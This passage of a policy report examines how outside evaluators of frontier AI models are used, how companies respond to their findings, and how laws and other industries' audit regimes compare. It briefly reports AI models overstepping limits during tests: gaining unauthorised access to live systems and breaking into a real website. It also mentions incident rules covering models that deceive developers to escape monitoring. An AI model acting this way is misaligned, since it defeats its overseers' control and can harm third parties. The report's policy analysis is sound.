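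Anthropic had similar arrangements with both governments. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found several weaknesses in the filters on its models, before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but in one case it decided a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguard to deal with the whole class of weakness. The second set of 1,000 attacks on Heron would test for this kind of repair.

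These cases refute the critics' strongest claim, that outside findings make no difference. They are much weaker evidence of what usually happens. OpenAI and Anthropic published both accounts on the same day, and companies presumably publicize their better examples. The UK's AI Security Institute welcomed the posts but referred readers to the companies' websites for details.

The findings were also unusually easy to act on. The testers had deep access and regular contact with the engineers, and they reported flaws that an engineer could repair. These cases fit the expectation that companies respond fastest when a repair is easy and improves the product, but they don't show what a company does when the right response is to delay a release. METR's complaint that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion about automated research is a different sort of finding, because no patch can fix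 it and accepting it might oblige the company to slow down.

These cases also don't show that the evaluator needs to be independent. A good auditor hired by the company could have reported the same flaws to the same engineers and seen them fixed just as quickly. Independence matters more when the company would prefer not to respond, because an evaluator who is free to publish can at least tell everyone else that the flaw is still there.

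Events in the summer of 2026 are harder to interpret. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests, after someone left an outside organisation's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK institute separately reported that it had found Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for tests and stricter controls on training by early September. The institute's finding may have contributed to these changes, but Anthropic already knew of its own three incidents, and the order of events doesn't show which led it to act.

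It is sometimes unclear who should fix a problem that an outside evaluator finds. Irregular, a firm that tests OpenAI's models, found that some of them had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the test. OpenAI could change its models, but the test also needed to change. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

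### What the companies have promised

In their safety frameworks, companies write more about getting outside evaluations than about using the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes three of these frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible". A company could meet any of these commitments without acting on what the evaluators find.

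*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's framework, which went a little further. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework decided to release a model, they first had to share any external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. This made it harder for the two executives to conceal a finding, but it didn't require anyone to respond to the evaluator, fix the problem or let the evaluator test the fix.

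### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American rules in three of these industries show how such mechanisms can work.

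The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and recommends changes but, like METR, can't order anyone to make them. Unlike a company that receives METR's recommendations, however, the Secretary of Transportation must by law reply to the board's in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation and give reasons for any refusal. The board then tracks the recommendation and records whether the response was acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration can order changes by issuing an airworthiness directive. After the directive's deadline, nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without the required inspection or repair.

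When a Food and Drug Administration inspector finds problems at a drug factory, she gives the company a written list of them. If the company replies within 15 business days, the agency considers its answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The agency publishes these letters and formally closes one only after verifying, usually through another inspection, that the company has corrected the problems. For serious violations, it can ask a court to stop production.

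In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board uses the threat of publicity to get audit firms to fix problems. When it criticises a firm's system of quality control, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not satisfied the board by then.

The aviation rule about written replies would be the easiest to copy. Under such a rule, Heron's maker might have 90 days to tell the university group whether it accepted the finding, and either what it would change and when, or why it refused. Companies need the right to refuse because evaluators make mistakes, and having to act on every finding would waste effort on false alarms. Readers could then use public documents to tell most of the rows in the earlier table apart, and a future version of the Belfer Center study could distinguish companies that disagreed with a finding from those that neglected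 it.

A reply is still only a statement by the company. Re-inspection, as used for medicines, would add the most for safeguards, because an evaluator can repeat an attack on Heron's filters much more easily than an inspector can return to a factory. The 12-month rule in finance suits flaws that would help attackers if they became public immediately. But 12 months would be far too long for a company that releases a major model every few months, because Heron might be replaced before the deadline.

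Two proposals would bring parts of this to AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a company publish a response to its evaluators that lists the recommendations it has adopted, who is responsible for each, the timeline and the progress so far. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) focuses on checking fixes. The company would send a record of its actions and reasons to the verifier and to the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the fix hadn't broken something else.

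Under that second proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full findings. A hospital using Heron would learn how it performed in the hospital's own setting, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. This is much better than telling customers nothing, and it lets someone other than the company notice when the company hasn't answered a finding.

Both proposals depend on the company being unable to suppress a finding before it has to respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that exit clauses in an evaluator's contract can keep adverse findings private. The companies' right to withdraw silently from METR's Frontier Risk Report could have had the same effect. If Heron's maker can end an evaluation when the results look bad and keep them confidential, a 90-day duty to reply to published findings will not apply to those results.

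## What laws accept as a check, and how compulsory audits have worked

A law could stop Heron's maker from ending an evaluation because the results looked bad. Most laws on advanced AI don't do this, because they don't require an outside evaluation. The European Union comes closest to requiring one, through a code of practice that companies may decline to sign.

### When the EU expects an outside evaluation

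The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must evaluate and stress-test the model and reduce the risks it finds, but the Act itself allows the company's own staff to do all of this.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter rule for the same models. A company that signs the chapter must have independent outside evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its internal tests. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The company gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity,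 its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

The company appoints the evaluators, so a firm it hires could qualify if the firm is independent and tests the model itself. A firm that only checked whether Heron's filters were working as described would not qualify. The company must also send any available outside reports to the EU's AI Office, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

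A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations. The first is that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, must not create any materially different danger, and must not differ in some other way that would raise the risk, such as having weaker safeguards. Suppose Heron has been through the full process and its maker now has two new models:

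| | Heron | Heron Lite | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting score | 57% | 49% | 71% |
| Hacking score | 40% | 33% | 62% |
| Other differences | None; this is the model for comparison | Smaller and cheaper, with the same filters | Can work alone for days |
| Outside evaluation needed? | Already assessed | No | Yes |

Heron Lite would lose its exemption if the company sold it without filters, even though its scores would be the same. Under any interpretation, Heron 2 needs outside evaluation because it is better at the two dangerous tasks and can do things Heron couldn't.

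This is a reasonable way to save scarce evaluators for the models that matter. But the company runs the benchmarks that decide whether it needs an outside evaluation, so the exemption is reliable only if the company elicits the model's capabilities well. If its staff tested Heron 2 without software tools and got 55% and 38%, the model might look exempt, and the outside evaluators best placed to notice the mistake would never see it.

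The second exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The company must have started looking early, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. This exemption could apply fairly often while so few groups can do the work.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, so a company that rejects the code still has to satisfy the Commission. For companies that sign, internal tests and a system card cannot replace an outside evaluation of Heron 2.

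### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California and New York, the two American states with laws on frontier models, took a different approach. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Several state bills then moved away from liability and toward transparency, including those that became California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

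SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A company that breaks these rules or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

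New York's version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, a reportable incident can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Disclosure can replace external evaluation under these laws. California's SB 53 requires Heron's maker to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved with a new model, and the company could presumably answer that it used none. But if its framework promised that outsiders would test Heron's hacking ability, skipping the test would break the law. Making voluntary promises enforceable is valuable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise outside testing only "as appropriate."

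The European and Californian rules overlap enough that one document can serve both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the EU chapter and partly on SB 53, and includes a section on independent external assessors. A company that used it in California would voluntarily be doing more than the state requires.

None of these laws requires an outsider to test how often a frontier model answers correctly. They deal with catastrophic or systemic risks, so they would not normally cover Heron's 92% score on medical questions.

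### California's approved auditors

Governor Newsom of California signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing risk. A State Assembly committee analysis described them as, in effect, "super-auditors". The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them.

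SB 813 does not require AI developers to hire an auditing organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An audit can, however, give a company some help in court. Suppose a patient sues the maker of the AI model Heron over a wrong dose. If the company had Heron audited under a standard recognised by the state, the audit is relevant evidence but "not conclusive". The patient could still win, for example by showing that the auditors never tested questions about children's medicines.

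That seems the right weight to give an audit, but SB 813 does less to make audits informative. A recognised organisation must report yearly on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found. The company it assesses may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing Heron, though the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

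The second law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from then on nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether Heron's maker follows its published framework would probably need to register, but a nonprofit that only tests whether Heron can hack probably would not.

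A June version of AB 1405, summarised by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they were auditing it. It would also have protected whistleblowers at audit firms and allowed the state to strike off auditors who broke the rules. The ban on job negotiations addresses a gap similar to the one Bak-Coleman found in the AEF-1 checklist.

OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Such fragmentation is a drawback, but a small one so far, because a developer can ignore SB 813 altogether.

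### What Newsom's experts were asked about embedding

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, had a more basic worry than fragmentation, which was that evaluators may not speak freely. They have told her they must be careful about what they say because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story. The story also cites a Carnegie survey in which about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

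On 23 September, Newsom named four experts to advise on his next steps: the technology executive Jason Goldman and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the proposals they were to consider. One would require frontier companies to bring in independent third parties to verify their safety frameworks and assess their evaluations.

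California released its AI safety recommendations on 18 November. They call for independent safety testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

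Testing at every stage is much more than SB 53 requires, and an evaluator who first sees Heron a month before release couldn't do it. But that wording alone doesn't require an evaluator to be based at the company, so a company might try to comply by letting a firm visit once during each stage.

A newer bill, the proposed Assure Act, is more explicit. It would place third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend California's rules to more companies and to the development of models, as Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Until the legislature acts, companies in California can choose whether to embed auditors.

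### Who would test, and who could block a release, under the federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would go further than any state law now in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and none would override stronger state laws.

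| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a release? | The government | The government, whose approval a company needs before release | The Commerce Secretary |
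| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval before release | Government-set standards that models must meet |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Bill; not law | Bill; not law | Discussion draft; not law |

The row on blocking matters most for whether company-commissioned audits and disclosures can replace external evaluation. Any of these proposals would allow somebody outside the company to stop the release, whereas the White House's voluntary accord sends a bad audit to a committee of the company's own board.

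MONITOR is a licensing system, so Heron 2 would stay off the market until the government approved it, whereas under FRONTIER it could go on the market unless the government blocked it. A licence therefore puts more of the burden of proof on the company.

The first version of FRONTIER, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. The revised bill drops that provision, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers much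 weaker than the July version.

SAFE would rely least on auditors the companies could choose. Its evaluators would work for the government and would test models before both internal and public use. Requiring tests before use might still not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. Having evaluators inside the company could therefore matter more than the requirement.

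Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at about 110 days, so a company might release five more models in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would at first have to use them without the new evaluators in place. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, Maloy. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

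### New York City's hiring audits

Writing a compulsory audit into law is easier than making it work. New York City has required one since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

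The audit's central calculation compares selection rates between groups. If a tool recommends 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women for interview, the selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the auditor divides the lower by the higher to get an "impact ratio" of 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer who published the 0.70 could keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

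In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13.

Some of that 95% of employers may not have broken the law. They may not have used hiring software at all, or their software may not have been covered, since the law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in the decision. An employer could decide for itself that its tool wasn't covered, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was right. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report can mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply.

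*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the low number. In interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, the researchers heard that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies thought their tools were exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the complaints fit what the students found.

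The New York State Comptroller then examined the enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

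The gap between one and 17 is the most telling result because both teams looked at the same companies, although the 17 were potential cases and not all would hold up. A regulator that waits for complaints about a hidden tool will receive very few, because rejected candidates who never got a notice don't know there is anything to complain about. Employers also had little to fear from first penalties of up to $500.

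### Yearly audits and researchers' data in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, a much better-equipped regime, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, such as harm to children or to elections. Once a year, it must pay an independent firm to audit whether it has met its duties.

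The rules address several weaknesses in paid auditing. The auditing firm can't have consulted for the platform on the same matters in the past year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The audit report becomes public, though the platform may remove confidential information. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. In the United States, AI companies have no similar duty to respond to evaluators.

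Researchers have a separate right to data. Since October 2025, they have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's private data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the application, the platform must hand over the data or request a change, for instance because disclosure would expose trade secrets. The regulator then decides on that request. Researchers can also ask for access to data that is already public.

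The audit and the data access serve different purposes. An auditor might check whether a video service followed its own process for protecting teenagers. A researcher could use the data to find out how often the service recommended videos about self-harm to teenagers. If staff carefully followed a bad process, the researcher would be more likely to discover the harm. Paying for an audit doesn't allow a platform to refuse her the data, so under this law neither check can replace the other.

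The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and most of the platforms received a negative overall opinion. Under the Commission's audit rules, a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a gap in an advertising database could be enough even if the platform had met every other duty. Still, the reports show that auditors chosen and paid by large companies will sometimes fail them in public.

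The audits were less useful for the broadest duties. An auditor can check whether an advertising database lists every advertisement, but there was no agreed standard for a good assessment of a platform's effect on teenagers' mental health. The audit rules also require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject them, but without accepted alternatives can easily end up judging the company by its own benchmarks.

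The first fine under the Act didn't depend on the audits. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. One of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public data. A legal right to data evidently doesn't guarantee access, but in this case a regulator could punish the company for obstructing it.

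### How far these lessons apply to AI models

Both regimes suggest that an audit requirement achieves little if companies can interpret its scope and nobody checks. New York's hiring law left employers to decide whether a tool was covered. The EU's AI code has a milder version of this problem, because a developer's own benchmarks help to decide whether its new model is exempt. The AI Office can examine the developer's reasoning, whereas New York's regulator seems not to have done so for most employers.

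The comparison with New York is too pessimistic in one way. The city has a vast number of employers and no list of those that use hiring software, but there are so few frontier AI developers that none could plausibly escape a regulator's notice for two years. Their fines under SB 53 would also be much larger, although $1 million is still small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

It is too optimistic in another way. A bias audit applies one agreed formula to records of past decisions. For a frontier model, the most serious failure may never have happened, so there may be no past cases to count. Auditing claims about Heron's accuracy would resemble the hiring audits, because someone can check its answers and publish a percentage. Auditing the claim that Heron won't turn against its operators would be more like auditing a platform's duty to protect teenagers' mental health, for which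 the auditors had no agreed measure. If a law simply required an audit of that claim, the result would probably be a report on whether the company had followed its own procedures.

Social networks were also already public when the EU passed the Digital Services Act, and much of the harm it addresses builds up over months, so a yearly audit and a slow request for data can still be useful. Heron, by contrast, could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Researchers can study a social network through its public data, but there would be no such data for a model that only the company's engineers use. A right of access based on the European one would have to let outsiders into the company, or at least onto its servers, before release.
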